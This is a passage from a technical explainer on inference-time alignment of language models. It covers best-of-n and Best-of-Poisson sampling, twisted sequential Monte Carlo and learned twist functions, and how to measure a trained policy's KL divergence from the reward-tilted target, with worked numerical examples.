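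Drawing $\exp(m\delta)$ responses is enough to find a kind of response with probability around $\exp(-m\delta)$, but not a much rarer kind. The best score per token among the draws therefore settles at the highest average achievable with a divergence of $\delta$ nats per token, which the target also achieves. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, provided the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on a similarly short stretch of text.

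A judge that scores the response itself fits this description if its context is limited, since its log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, but a judge that scores a verdict on the whole response generally does not. Current language models don't behave much like the theorem's limit, because their context is usually longer than the response. The theorem also doesn't reduce the number of draws needed, because $\exp(m\delta)$ still grows exponentially with length.

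Even where the theorem applies, the distributions can differ greatly. Yang and colleagues give an example with two independent tokens. Under best-of-2, the highest-scoring token appears in each position 33.4 per cent of the time. If the positions were still independent, it would appear in both 11.2 per cent of the time, but it does so 7.8 per cent of the time. Best-of-2 therefore makes the tokens dependent, whereas every target in this setting keeps them independent.

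For longer text, a divergence that vanishes per token can still be large in total. Suppose the judge's log-likelihood is normally distributed across reference responses with a variance of 20. At $\beta = 1$, the target has the same variance, a mean score 20 nats higher, and a target-to-reference KL of 10 nats. With $e^{10}$ draws, or about 22,000, best-of-n raises the mean by about 18 nats, and its policy-to-target KL is about 0.9 nats. But best-of-n scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats, compared with 4.5 for the target. About 2 per cent of target responses score more than two standard deviations below the target's mean, and best-of-22,000 outputs such a response with a probability of around $e^{-148}$. The target-to-policy KL is therefore about 18 nats, higher than the reference model's 10.

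### Drawing a random number of responses

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant called Best-of-Poisson. It draws a number $n'$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, generates $n'+1$ responses and keeps the best. The extra response is needed because $n'$ can be zero. Since $\mu$ can be any positive number, a developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly, whereas the $n$ in best-of-n must be a whole number.

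Their analysis replaces each score by its quantile $u$. Given $n'$, the best of the draws has a quantile of at most $u$ with probability $u \cdot u^{n'}$. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

$$\Pr(\text{best quantile} \le u) = u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)},$$

and differentiating gives the density $(1+\mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$. If the reward is the quantile itself, the target density is proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, which has a similar exponential shape. Khalaf and colleagues choose $\beta$ so that both distributions have the same average reward, then compare their divergences from the reference model. They find numerically that Best-of-Poisson's is higher by at most 0.007 nats. When the average rewards are equal, this difference is exactly the policy-to-target KL. Their formulas give 0.0007 nats for an average of four draws, while ordinary best-of-4 is 0.019 nats from its own matching target.

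The sampler can remove the error by redrawing the Poisson number whenever it is zero, instead of adding one to it. The best quantile is then at most $u$ with probability $(e^{\mu u}-1)/(e^{\mu}-1)$, which is exactly the target for quantile rewards with $\beta = 1/\mu$.

This near-equality does not carry over to a target built from raw log-likelihoods. Best-of-Poisson, like best-of-n, uses only the ranking, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Quantiles run from 0 to 1, so at $\beta = 1$ the best response's weight is at most $e$ times the worst one's, whereas raw likelihoods can differ by many orders of magnitude. In the four-response example, Best-of-Poisson with an average of two draws is 0.070 nats from the $\beta = 1$ target, slightly further than best-of-2. Its minimum distance is 0.047 nats, at an average of about 2.75 draws.

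### Is best-of-n nearly optimal?

Researchers often plot a method's average reward against its KL from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues note that on such plots, best-of-n matched or outperformed policies trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in several experiments. No policy can have a higher average reward than the target with the same KL, so wherever best-of-n came out ahead, the trained policies had not reached their optimum. Plots that use $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL of best-of-n overstate it, so the actual tradeoff between reward and KL is at least as good as they show.

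The best theoretical argument that best-of-n is near-optimal uses the *win rate*, the probability that a response from the policy outscores an independent response from the reference model, with ties counting half. For continuous scores, best-of-n has a win rate of $n/(n+1)$, because the reference response is the best of all $n+1$ draws with probability $1/(n+1)$. The win rate is also the average quantile, so the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL is the target for quantile rewards. The policy-to-target KL between best-of-n and the target with the same win rate is at most 0.023 nats, reached at $n = 3$.

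By the same measure, best-of-n beats redrawing until a score passes a threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that if a fraction $q$ of reference responses pass, the threshold rule has a win rate of $1 - q/2$ and a KL of $\log(1/q)$. At best-of-10's KL of 1.4 nats, its win rate is about 88 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for best-of-10. With an average of ten draws, its win rate rises to 95 per cent, but its KL rises to 2.3 nats. Someone who cares more about the number of draws than about drift from the reference model may therefore prefer the threshold rule.

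When the vertical axis shows the reward itself, how close best-of-n comes to optimal depends on how the rewards are spaced. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three responses, whose reference probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 has an average reward of 0.277 at a KL of 0.598 nats, while the target with the same KL has an average reward of 0.373. The target produces the best response 41 per cent of the time and the middle one 18 per cent. Best-of-5 produces them 23 and 54 per cent of the time, because it selects by rank, which doesn't reflect that the top reward is five times the next. In this example, best-of-n approaches the optimal curve only at around 50 draws, when it nearly always finds the top response.

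Yang and colleagues also tested judges and reference models with random probabilities. With more than 1,000 possible responses, best-of-n was always within 0.01 nats of the target for $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten, the distance could be larger but stayed below 0.5 nats. Random judges may be unusually favourable to best-of-n. If a judge's probabilities are independent uniform draws, rescaled to sum to one, their logarithms follow almost exactly the exponential shape that makes best-of-n match the target.

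A similar trade-off does imply a similar distribution in one precise sense. If a policy's KL from the reference model is no greater than the target's and its average reward is lower by $\varepsilon$, then Yang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

This follows from the loss identity in the first section, because the policy's shortfall on the objective equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ and is at most $\varepsilon$. In the four-response example, best-of-2 has the same KL as the target at $\beta = 1.31$, and its average log-likelihood is $-1.786$, compared with $-1.735$ for the target. The upper bound on its policy-to-target KL is therefore 0.039 nats, which is also the actual value.

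This guarantee covers only the target whose KL matches the policy's, and a developer who has fixed $\beta$ for other reasons may want a different target. The guarantee is also weak when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a reward gap of 0.05 nats allows a divergence of 0.5. If the plot shows win rates, the guarantee applies to the target for quantile rewards, not to the product of models.

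A policy can also drop responses and still have a small policy-to-target KL. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three responses whose reference probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. They point out that best-of-n and the optimal policy have nearly the same trade-off between win rate and KL, although their distributions can be very different. With five draws, best-of-n has a win rate of 74.2 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent for the optimal policy at the same KL. But the optimal policy gives the worst response 2.9 per cent of the time, while best-of-5 gives it 0.24 per cent of the time.

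## Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling, importance reweighting and best-of-n usually score a response only once it is complete, so they use as much compute on a draft that goes wrong at its third token as on a good one. Sequential Monte Carlo extends several partial responses, called particles, in parallel. It scores them along the way and from time to time replaces the unpromising ones with copies of the promising ones. To identify the promising ones, it uses a twist function, which estimates from a partial response the average weight its completions will receive. With a good twist, the compute needed can grow polynomially with response length instead of exponentially. The sampler still converges to the target as the number of particles grows even if the twist is bad, but it wastes particles.

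### The algorithm

The inputs are a proposal $q$ that supplies next tokens, a number of particles $N$ and a twist function $\psi$. Set $\psi = 1$ for the empty response and $\psi(y) = w(y)$ for a complete one, so that the last step always uses the judge's real score. Start with $N$ empty particles, each with a running weight of 1, then repeat these steps:

1. Extend each unfinished particle $h$ by a token $v$ drawn from $q(v\mid h)$.
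2. Multiply its running weight by the incremental weight
$$g(v\mid h) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h)}{q(v\mid h)}\cdot\frac{\psi(hv)}{\psi(h)}.$$
3. Compute the effective sample size of the running weights. If it has fallen below a chosen fraction of $N$, resample: draw $N$ particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their running weights, and give every copy the old average weight.

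When all the particles have ended, the mean of their running weights estimates $Z$. The sampler then outputs one response by picking a particle with probability proportional to its running weight.

If the sampler never resamples, the incremental weights of a response multiply to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)/q(y)$, because each twist value in a numerator cancels with the same value in the next denominator. This product is the ordinary importance weight, so importance reweighting is the special case without resampling. Resampling with a constant twist doesn't help. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) notes that standard sequential Monte Carlo gets no guidance at intermediate steps when the target has only a weight at the end.

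In the four-response example, suppose the proposal is the reference model and the twist is the probability the judge gives the first token, 0.8 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*. Out of 1,000 particles, about 500 start with each token. Resampling turns these into 800 and 200, which is a step in the wrong direction, since only 47 per cent of the target starts with *a*. The particles then draw their second tokens, and the final incremental weight is $w(y)$ divided by the twist of the first token:

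| Response | Particles | Final incremental weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ac* | 720 | 0.1 | 72 |
| *ad* | 80 | 0.9 | 72 |
| *bc* | 180 | 0.9 | 162 |
| *bd* | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 308 |

Dividing the last column by 308 gives 0.234, 0.234, 0.526 and 0.006, which matches the target exactly. The average incremental weight was 0.5 at the first token and 0.308 at the second, and their product is $Z = 0.154$.

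### Why any twist gives an unbiased estimate of Z

The estimate of $Z$ is unbiased for any number of particles and almost any twist. This follows from how one round of the algorithm changes the expected total weight on a partial response. Resampling makes an expected $N W_i/\sum_j W_j$ copies of a particle with running weight $W_i$ and gives each copy weight $\sum_j W_j/N$, so the expected total weight of the copies is still $W_i$. Extending a particle $h$ adds token $v$ with probability $q(v\mid h)$ and multiplies the weight by $g(v\mid h)$. The $q$ cancels, so the expected weight on $hv$ is $W_i\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h)\,\psi(hv)/\psi(h)$.

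Over a whole response, the intermediate twists cancel as well. In expectation, a complete response $y$ contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$ to the mean running weight, and summing over responses gives $Z$. The argument still holds if the sampler resamples only when the effective sample size is low, because that decision depends only on the current weights. Chan and colleagues state the one condition on the twist, which is that it may be zero only where no completion has any probability under the target.

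The sampler's output is a biased draw from the target. With one particle, resampling has no effect, so the output is a draw from the proposal. As with soft best-of-n, the bias disappears only as $N$ grows.

### The best twist

For the particles to follow the target at every step, the distribution after resampling, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)\,\psi(h)$, should match the target's own distribution over beginnings. The target probability that a response begins with $h$ is

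$$\sum_z \pi^*(hz) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)}{Z}\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid h)\,w(hz),$$

where $z$ runs over all completions. The best twist is therefore

$$\psi^*(h) = \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid h)\,w(hz),$$

the average final weight when the reference model completes $h$. Multiplying the twist by a constant at each length changes nothing, because it multiplies every particle's weight equally. If the judge scores a fixed verdict and $\lambda = \beta = 1$, $\psi^*(h)$ is the chance that the finished response will receive that verdict.

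In the example, the reference model follows *a* with *c* 90 per cent of the time, so $\psi^*(a) = 0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.1 \times 0.72 = 0.144$. Likewise, $\psi^*(b) = 0.9 \times 0.18 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.164$. The judge's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 favour *a* by four to one, while the best twist slightly favours *b*. The difference arises because 0.72 of the judge's 0.8 for *a* comes from *a* followed by *d*, and the reference model follows *a* with *d* only 10 per cent of the time.

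Averaging over one token at a time gives the recursion

$$\psi^*(h) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h)\,\psi^*(hv).$$

Setting $V(h) = \beta\log\psi^*(h)$ turns this into

$$V(h) = \beta\log\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h)\,e^{V(hv)/\beta}, \qquad V(y) = r(y) \text{ for complete responses}.$$

This is the Bellman equation of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, and $V$ is its *soft value function*. "Soft" refers to the log of a sum of exponentials, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* describes as emulating a soft maximum over trajectories. For small $\beta$, $V(h)$ is close to the highest reward the reference model can reach from $h$, and for large $\beta$ it is close to the average reward. For the empty response, $V$ equals $\beta\log Z$, the maximum of the training objective.

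### What resampling saves

Two tokens are too few for resampling to help. With a large number $N$ of particles drawn from the reference model, the squared relative error of the estimate of $Z$ is about $0.83/N$ without resampling. Resampling after the first token raises it to $0.88/N$ with the best twist and $1.30/N$ with the judge's misleading probabilities. Under the best twist, the first token carries so little information that resampling mostly adds noise.

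The result is different for a response made of ten independent pairs of tokens, each distributed as in the example. After any whole number of pairs, the best twist is proportional to the product of the judge's probabilities for those pairs. The judge's prefix probability is therefore a perfect twist at the end of each pair, although it is misleading in the middle of one. If the sampler resamples after every pair, its estimate of $Z$ is a product of ten independent averages, and the squared relative error is exactly $(1 + 0.83/N)^{10} - 1$. For importance reweighting, the squared relative error is $(1.83^{10} - 1)/N$.

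| Pairs | Relative error, importance reweighting | Relative error, resampling after each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 42 | 0.42 |

Both columns are for 100 particles. Doubling the length multiplies the error of importance reweighting by about 20, but it multiplies the error of the resampled estimate by less than 1.5.

In practice, twists are imperfect at every step, and the errors compound. If a twist violates the recursion by 5 per cent per step, always in the same direction, it can be wrong by a factor of 17,000 over 200 steps. At 0.5 per cent per step, the factor is 2.7. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove more generally that sequential Monte Carlo needs computation polynomial in $T$ for a response of $T$ steps if the error per step is at most of order $1/T$ and the twist never changes by more than a fixed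 factor in one step. They also prove that any method without a twist to guide it can need computation exponential in $T$. A single particle that follows an imperfect twist without correction cannot get arbitrarily close to the target.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the distance from the target for a given number of particles. Let $C$ be the largest ratio of target to reference probability for any single next step, and let $D$ bound the chi-squared divergence between the target's distribution over beginnings and the one the twist induces. With the reference model as the proposal and $H$ steps, the total variation distance of the output from the target is at most

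$$H\sqrt{\frac{C\,(D+1)}{N}}.$$

For 100 steps, $C = 10$ and $D = 1$, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes 20 million particles. This is a worst case, and the ten-pair example shows that far fewer can suffice. However, Golowich and colleagues prove that some problems require at least on the order of $\sqrt{H}$ particles even when the twist is perfect, because repeated resampling adds noise.

They tested both quantities on a task with a known answer, in which the reference model and the target are the same language model with different prompts. The best twist is then a ratio of two known prefix probabilities. Sampling error rose with the gap between the next-step distributions when the twist was exact, and with the twist's error when the proposal was exact.

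### Building the twist into the proposal

Drawing tokens from the reference model and then discarding the bad ones is wasteful if the twist could have steered the draw. For a given twist, the proposal that minimises the variance of the next incremental weight is

$$q(v\mid h) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h)\,\psi(hv)}{\sum_{v'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(v'\mid h)\,\psi(hv')},$$

which Zhao and colleagues call the twist-induced proposal. The incremental weight becomes

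$$g(h) = \frac{\sum_{v'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(v'\mid h)\,\psi(hv')}{\psi(h)},$$

and no longer depends on which token the sampler drew. With the best twist, the recursion makes this ratio the same for every particle. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states the consequence for image generators and similar models, and it holds for text too: the proposal is then exactly the target, so one particle is enough. In the example, the best twist makes the proposal start with *a* with probability $0.072/0.154$, the target's 47 per cent.

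When the twist is the judge's prefix probabilities, the twist-induced proposal is the step-wise product, and the incremental weights are the rescaling terms $L$ that correct it. In the example, the first incremental weight is the same for every particle, so the sampler doesn't resample, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo is the same as importance reweighting of the step-wise product.

The twist-induced proposal needs a twist value for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Zhao and colleagues use a network that outputs all of them in one pass. At the last token, the true weight comes from the judge instead of the network, and scoring every possible ending would take tens of thousands of judge calls, so they draw that token using a learned approximation to $w$ and correct the approximation's error in the final weight.

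When the reference model is the proposal, its probabilities cancel from the incremental weight, leaving only $\psi(hv)/\psi(h)$. The sampler then doesn't need token probabilities, so it can be used with models whose interface returns only text. *NeSyFS* (2026) uses GPT-5 as both reference model and proposal for an agent's plans, and sets the ratio of twists based on the progress each step makes on the task.

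### Where twists come from

The exact twist requires a sum over all completions, so every practical sampler approximates it. The approximation that takes the least extra compute is the judge's probability for the partial response, which the judge already computes when it scores the text token by token. Its error is the factor that the step-wise product leaves out. This approximation is available only if the judge scores the response itself. A judge that scores a verdict gives no probability for the partial response, although one could prompt it for a verdict on the unfinished text.

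Rollouts work with any judge. The sampler lets the reference model finish a partial response $M$ times and averages the weights. The average is correct in expectation, but it is noisy with few rollouts. After *a*, nine rollouts in ten end in *c*, with a weight of 0.08, and the tenth ends in *d*, with a weight of 0.72. With four rollouts, there is a 66 per cent chance that none ends in *d*, and the estimate is then 0.08 instead of 0.144. Ten particles of 200 tokens, with four rollouts at every token, require about 800,000 extra tokens and almost 8,000 judge calls. For a rare verdict, nearly every rollout has a weight close to zero, so the estimates carry little information.

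A learned twist moves this cost into training. Zhao and colleagues introduced *contrastive twist learning*, which minimises the KL divergence from the target's distribution over beginnings to the one that the twist induces, summed over all lengths. For parameters $\theta$, the training step at each length follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi^*}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\psi_\theta(h)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi_\psi}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\psi_\theta(h)\right],$$

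where $\pi_\psi(h)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)\,\psi_\theta(h)$. It raises the twist on beginnings of target responses and lowers it on beginnings that the current twist favours. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence because it penalises omissions, in the hope that an inaccurate early twist would not prune beginnings that lead to good responses. The difficulty is that it needs target samples to train a tool for producing target samples. If rejection sampling is feasible, it can supply them. Otherwise the current sampler produces approximate ones, which it weights by the judge's true score.

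Soft Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method, trains the twist to satisfy the recursion. Its loss is the squared difference between $\log\psi(h)$ and $\log\sum_v\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h)\,\psi(hv)$, plus a term that matches the final twist to the true weight. The training text can come from any distribution, but information about the final score propagates back through the response only one token at a time.

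The other two methods in Zhao and colleagues' comparison are classifiers. SIXO learns to tell beginnings of target responses from beginnings of reference responses. With equal numbers of each, the log-odds of a perfect classifier are $\log(\pi^*(h)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(h))$, which is $\log\psi^*(h)$ minus a constant. FUDGE trains on completions from the reference model and learns to predict the judge's verdict on a finished response given only its beginning. Its best prediction is the average probability of the verdict, which is $\psi^*(h)$. FUDGE needs no target samples, but when the verdict is rare, almost all of its training examples are negative.

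Of the four losses, contrastive learning gave the twist-induced proposal closest to the target for toxic stories and product reviews, while SIXO did best when the model had to fill in missing text.

### Is a learned twist still "without reinforcement learning"?

Samplers that use prefix probabilities or rollouts require no training. Soft Q-learning is reinforcement learning. The other losses are supervised or likelihood-based, but they estimate the same soft value function.

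Learning $\psi^*$ is easier than ordinary reinforcement learning because $\psi^*$ is an average under the reference model, which stays fixed. In most reinforcement learning, the value of a state depends on the policy followed from that state, and that policy changes during training. Zhao and colleagues describe learning the twist as policy evaluation of the reference model. FUDGE, for example, amounts to training a classifier on finished responses.

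The twist-induced proposal can nevertheless be described as a policy, since it is a distribution over next tokens, computed by a trained network and shaped by the reward. Zhao and colleagues compare the twist to a critic and the proposal to an actor, the two networks that many reinforcement-learning algorithms train together. A later paper, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025), uses a modified contrastive loss to train a complete language model as a proposal for low-reward responses. It then lowers the probability of those responses in a second model while reinforcement learning trains that model. Zhao and colleagues remark that PPO could have trained the proposal instead, but they preferred a loss that covers many different kinds of bad output.

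Errors in a trained policy directly affect its output, whereas errors in a twist make the weights uneven, and the weights correct these errors if there are enough particles. A developer who samples from the twist-induced proposal with a single particle loses this advantage and is just sampling from a trained policy, regardless of the loss used to train it.

### Plain and twisted sampling on a rare target

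In 2024, Zhao and colleagues compared the samplers on their target of stories rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic. The stories came from TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters. They trained the twist with the contrastive loss on approximate target samples and judged each sampler by how tightly its estimates bounded $\log Z$ from above and below.

Importance reweighting with the reference model as the proposal generally found no qualifying stories. Sequential Monte Carlo with the same proposal and the learned twist found some, and with enough particles its bounds became tight, which implies that its output was close to the target. The twist-induced proposal did the same with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling made no visible difference with that proposal, because the twist had already guided the choice of tokens.

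The experiment shows that a learned twist can guide sampling to responses the reference model almost never produces. It doesn't separate the benefit of sequential Monte Carlo from that of a well-trained proposal, and the best results needed only the proposal. A small model with short outputs is also an easy test, because errors in the twist have few steps over which to accumulate.

### Two prompts or two models

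Chan and colleagues tested a sampler that needs no twist training. They combined two language models, or one model with two different prompts, and used their combined prefix probabilities as the twist. Their product gives each model an exponent of one half, so it is less sharp than the reinforcement-learning target, but the same algorithm applies to both.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Chan and colleagues used 10 particles, resampled when the effective sample size fell below 9, and evaluated 100 problems per task with five random seeds. Accuracy was the share of the total weight on correct answers. The table compares the better of two prompts, on the left of each arrow, with the product of the two:

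| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 → 41.2 | 13.6 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| Database queries | 36.9 → 41.9 | 54.5 → 56.2 | 36.4 → 35.7 |
| JSON documents | 86.1 → 88.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 | 87.8 → 87.1 |
| School mathematics | 73.6 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 77.2 | 15.4 → 33.1 |
| Multiple choice | 58.3 → 54.5 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 77.2 → 75.3 |

The product beat the better prompt in eight of fifteen cases, each time by more than the 95 per cent confidence intervals. It did worse in the other seven, including all three multiple-choice cases. The largest loss, on school mathematics with Qwen, came from combining a prompt that scored 84.8 per cent with one that scored 66.8. Chan and colleagues found that combining prompts helps most on problems where both succeed some of the time. If one prompt already solves a problem and the other fails, the product mostly dilutes the better one.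 Combining two different models on the same prompt gave similar gains.

Some of the benefit comes from correcting the step-wise product. On word sorting with Phi, the step-wise product scored 26.2 per cent, no better than the better prompt alone, and the corrected sampler scored 28.5 per cent. The gain came from the importance weights, and resampling contributed little, as one would expect when the proposal already incorporates the twist. In a separate test, which used the minimum of the two probabilities instead of their product, accuracies with and without resampling differed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

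Chan and colleagues tested whether a better approximation improves accuracy by using the average of $\log\hat Z$, where $\hat Z$ is the estimate of $Z$. This average is at most $\log Z$ minus the sampler's KL divergence from the target, so a higher value lowers the upper bound on that divergence. For products of models, $\log\hat Z$ correlated positively with accuracy on most combinations of task and model. For averages of models, the correlation was weak and usually negative. No correlation should be expected for an equally weighted average, because its accuracy is the mean of its members' accuracies however well one samples from it.

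The estimate levelled off at around 10 to 25 particles, although, as with importance reweighting, a plateau doesn't prove convergence.

Generating a JSON document took Llama 0.33 seconds on its own, 1.9 seconds with the step-wise product and 4.6 seconds with 10 particles. Qwen's times were similar. With 75 particles, the two models took about 20 and 26 seconds. Models that split text into different tokens have to be combined byte by byte, which takes more steps and more work per step. With 10 particles, this took between 76 and 155 seconds.

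### Losing diversity

At each resampling step, some particles are copied several times and others are dropped. Copies of the same particle differ only in the tokens sampled afterwards. Even if all the weights are equal, resampling ten particles at every token leaves them all descended from a single particle after about 18 tokens on average. In a 200-token response, the ten finished texts would typically share all but roughly the last 20 tokens. The effective sample size doesn't measure this loss of diversity, because it depends only on the weights, which are equal again immediately after resampling.

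A developer who treats the ten particles from one run as independent samples will greatly underestimate the diversity of the target, because the particles share an opening. The same problem affects estimates of averages, such as how often target responses contain an error, if the error tends to occur early. Outputs can still be varied if the developer runs the sampler afresh for each one, since each run produces a new opening.

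A misleading twist can eliminate good openings before the judge scores them, and the final weights cannot restore an opening that has no particles left. In the four-response example with ten particles, a sampler that uses the judge's prefix probabilities as its twist drops every response starting with *b* in 15 per cent of runs, although these responses make up 53 per cent of the target. With the best twist, this happens in 1 per cent of runs.

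Resampling only when the effective sample size is low reduces the loss of diversity. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds Metropolis–Hastings steps after resampling. Each step proposes a rewritten version of a particle and accepts it with a probability chosen to preserve the intended distribution. Accepted rewrites make copies differ again, but every proposed rewrite requires additional generation.

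### Learned twists on harder targets and larger models

*Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) returned to the toxic-story task with a harder target, which weights stories by the tenth power of the classifier's probability. Rejection sampling accepted only 0.06 per cent of draws. A small network is preferable for the twist because it has to run for every particle at every token, but a small network trained with the contrastive loss performed poorly because good examples were rare.

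To fix this, they fine-tuned the story model on the sampler's output, trained a new twist for the fine-tuned model, and repeated the process. The weights are still computed relative to the original reference model, so the target stays the same. Over two rounds, the KL divergence from the target to the twist-induced proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.02 nats, nearly all of it in the first round. By the exponential rule for importance reweighting, that reduces the number of draws needed from about 2,900 to about 1,100, so the proposal was still far from the target. Even so, the samples came closer to the target's combination of toxicity and variety than samples from models fine-tuned with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, or with DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

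*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) trains a twist for LLaDA-8B, a model about 240 times the size of TinyStories. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. A particle is therefore a partly masked text, and the twist still estimates the average weight of its completions. The twist is a small addition to LLaDA's last layer and increases the time per pass by about 5 per cent or less, which largely removes the trade-off between accuracy and speed.

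The reward was the score of a separate 8-billion-parameter preference model. For the same running time, the contrastive twist achieved higher rewards than best-of-n, rollouts or a twist trained by regression on the average weight. Its lead over best-of-n was larger on a second preference model that was not used in training or sampling, so the gain did not come only from exploiting the first model's flaws. Rollouts did badly because each one required a call to the preference model. On a smaller text model, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning produced repetitive output, while the twisted sampler reached comparable reward with more variety. Kim, Yoon and colleagues caution that their method needs good approximate samples from the target distribution during training, which are hard to obtain when rewards are sparse or noisy, and that it is worthwhile mainly when a developer needs many samples.

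Developers already train models for mathematics that could serve as twists. A process reward model scores a partial solution, ideally by the probability that it will lead to a correct answer. This probability is $\psi^*$ for a judge that returns 1 for correct answers and 0 for others. Golowich and colleagues used a process reward model to guide 32 particles on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They compared this sampler with best-of-32, running each method 100 times per problem. The sampler was more accurate on most problems, but it also has to call the reward model on unfinished solutions.

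Unlike in their prompt-switching test, a twist closer to the ideal $\psi^*$ did not bring better results. Accuracy was often higher on problems where the process reward model was further from $\psi^*$. Golowich and colleagues conclude that closeness to the target may be the wrong measure of success on such problems. The target there is the reference model restricted to correct answers, and a sampler can answer correctly every time while producing only a few of the solutions the target contains.

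## Measuring how far a trained policy is from the target

A trained policy assigns a probability to every response, so we can measure in nats how far it is from the target. This requires samples from the policy and an estimate of $\log Z$, and preferably some exact samples from the target. The obvious estimate of $\log Z$ is too low on average, which makes a policy look closer to the target than it is. Few researchers have published such measurements, and the most detailed ones are on small models. In one of those tests, PPO ended further from the target than another method that used the same network, even when measured by the divergence that PPO is supposed to minimise.

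### Two distances

Substituting $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)/Z$ for $\pi^*(y)$ in the definitions of the two divergences gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)}\right] + \log Z,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)}{\pi(y)}\right] - \log Z.$$

Zhao and colleagues evaluate trained policies with these two formulas. The policy-to-target KL needs samples from the policy, and the target-to-policy KL needs samples from the target. Both also need $\log Z$, because the reference model and the judge give only the product $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$, which doesn't sum to one.

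The policy-to-target KL, multiplied by $\beta$, is the gap between the policy's value on the training objective and the maximum possible value. It is sensitive to responses the policy produces too often, while the target-to-policy KL is sensitive to responses it produces too rarely. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the reference model is right half the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The target is then almost always right. The untrained reference model has a policy-to-target KL of 4.31 nats, because half of its output consists of wrong answers that the target almost never gives. Its target-to-policy KL is only 0.69 nats, because it still gives each correct answer half the probability that the target does. In *GIST*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this asymmetry to choose training data. They find that correct responses the policy produces too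 rarely dominate the target-to-policy KL, while wrong responses it produces too often dominate the policy-to-target KL.

Either divergence can be infinite. If the target gives wrong answers zero probability, the policy-to-target KL is infinite for any policy that can produce one. Dymetman points out that the target-to-policy KL remains finite in that case, provided the policy gives every correct response some probability. It is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response the target can produce.

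Ranking two policies doesn't require $\log Z$, which is the same for both. But without it, one cannot tell whether the better policy is close to the target or both are far away. The term also cancels from the sum of the two divergences, so an error in $\log Z$ shifts them by equal amounts in opposite directions. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion language models, states the same cancellation for its own likelihood estimates.

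### Why the obvious estimate is too low

The average weight of a batch, $\hat Z$, is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, but $\log\hat Z$ underestimates $\log Z$ on average. This is because the logarithm is concave, so an underestimate of $Z$ lowers $\log\hat Z$ more than an equally large overestimate raises it. For large batches of $n$ draws, the average shortfall is about $(\rho - 1)/(2n)$, where $\rho$ is the average squared weight divided by $Z^2$.

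The consequences are worst when the batch comes from the policy being tested. With a single draw, the estimate of $\log Z$ is the logarithm of one importance weight, and its average is exactly $\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first formula then gives an average policy-to-target KL of zero for every policy, however far it is from the target. Larger batches give an average estimate between zero and the true value. In the four-response example, the untrained reference model is 0.249 nats from the target, but batches of ten give 0.211 on average. The same error makes the target-to-policy KL look too large, so it makes a policy look better than it is only when measured by the policy-to-target KL, which reinforcement learning minimises.

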